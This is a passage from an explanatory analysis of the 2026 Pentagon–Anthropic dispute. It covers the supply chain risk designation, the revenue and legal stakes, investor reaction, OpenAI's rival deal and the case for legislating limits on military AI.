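The designation put far more revenue at stake than the contract did. Anthropic told the California court that if the full restrictions stood, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. If that meant $3 billion, the loss would be 30 times the contract's average yearly value and about a fifth of the February revenue rate.

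Agreeing to the department's terms would have required almost no engineering, since the two limits were only in the contract. In the condition p × L > C, C therefore consisted mostly of what the limits meant to Anthropic's managers, staff and reputation. The company told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Hegseth had made the threat in person and set a deadline, so p was probably high, but Anthropic still refused. It may have valued the limits at billions of dollars, or it may have expected the courts to reduce L, as Judge Lin did 27 days after the ban.

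Some of the damage came from other companies' caution. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, many of them worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for non-weapons work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

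The California ruling did not end this uncertainty, because the FASCSA designation remains in force. MeriTalk reported in April that the designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. It is not always clear which work counts as part of a contract. If a shipbuilder uses Claude both to design parts for the navy and to run its payroll, the design work is clearly covered. But the federal rule bars excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", and lawyers cannot say for certain whether that includes payroll. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

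Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly. The nine-month total and quarterly growth rates given earlier imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.5 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Revenue might have grown faster without the ban. By its own estimate, Anthropic lost billions of dollars of business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. With demand exceeding its computing capacity, it could probably sell other customers the capacity that defence contractors stopped buying.

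Investors were not deterred either. By September Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion, which made the D.C. Circuit sceptical that the supply chain risk label had ruined its reputation. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic listed, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Its shares were already falling towards the $83 offer price that morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so the fall is weak evidence that his remark hurt them.

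### What the Pentagon got

After a specific request from the department, a large customer, Anthropic agreed in negotiations to drop all but two of its restrictions on Claude. This was probably an effect of the department's purchasing power, although Anthropic had already written looser rules for the military, and there is no record that it first refused to drop the other restrictions. The two sides never signed a new contract, so it is unclear how many of these concessions took effect.

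The pressure failed to remove the two remaining limits, which Anthropic was still defending in its October petition. In the CNBC interview, Michael complained of broader restrictions, saying Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. He may have meant the commercial terms that apply to many contractors, which are stricter than those for the department.

The department found it hard to stop using Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, which began within days of the ban. In April, while its designation was in force, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain.

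The Pentagon had another supplier in OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater". But in July OpenAI published principles saying that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

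If OpenAI's contracts forbid those uses even where the law allows them, the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic, which would support Judge Lin's view that the department was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. If the contracts forbid only what is already illegal, the department got the all-lawful-uses term it wanted, and Anthropic's refusal mainly sent the work to a less demanding competitor. Public descriptions of the contracts do not settle which is true.

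Anthropic would have had more leverage if its rivals had refused the same two uses, because the department would have had to accept the limits or do without the best models. Developers who agreed on such limits among themselves could be accused of collusion. A law would avoid that problem, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. If Congress banned the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for all lawful uses would no longer cover them, whichever company supplied the model.
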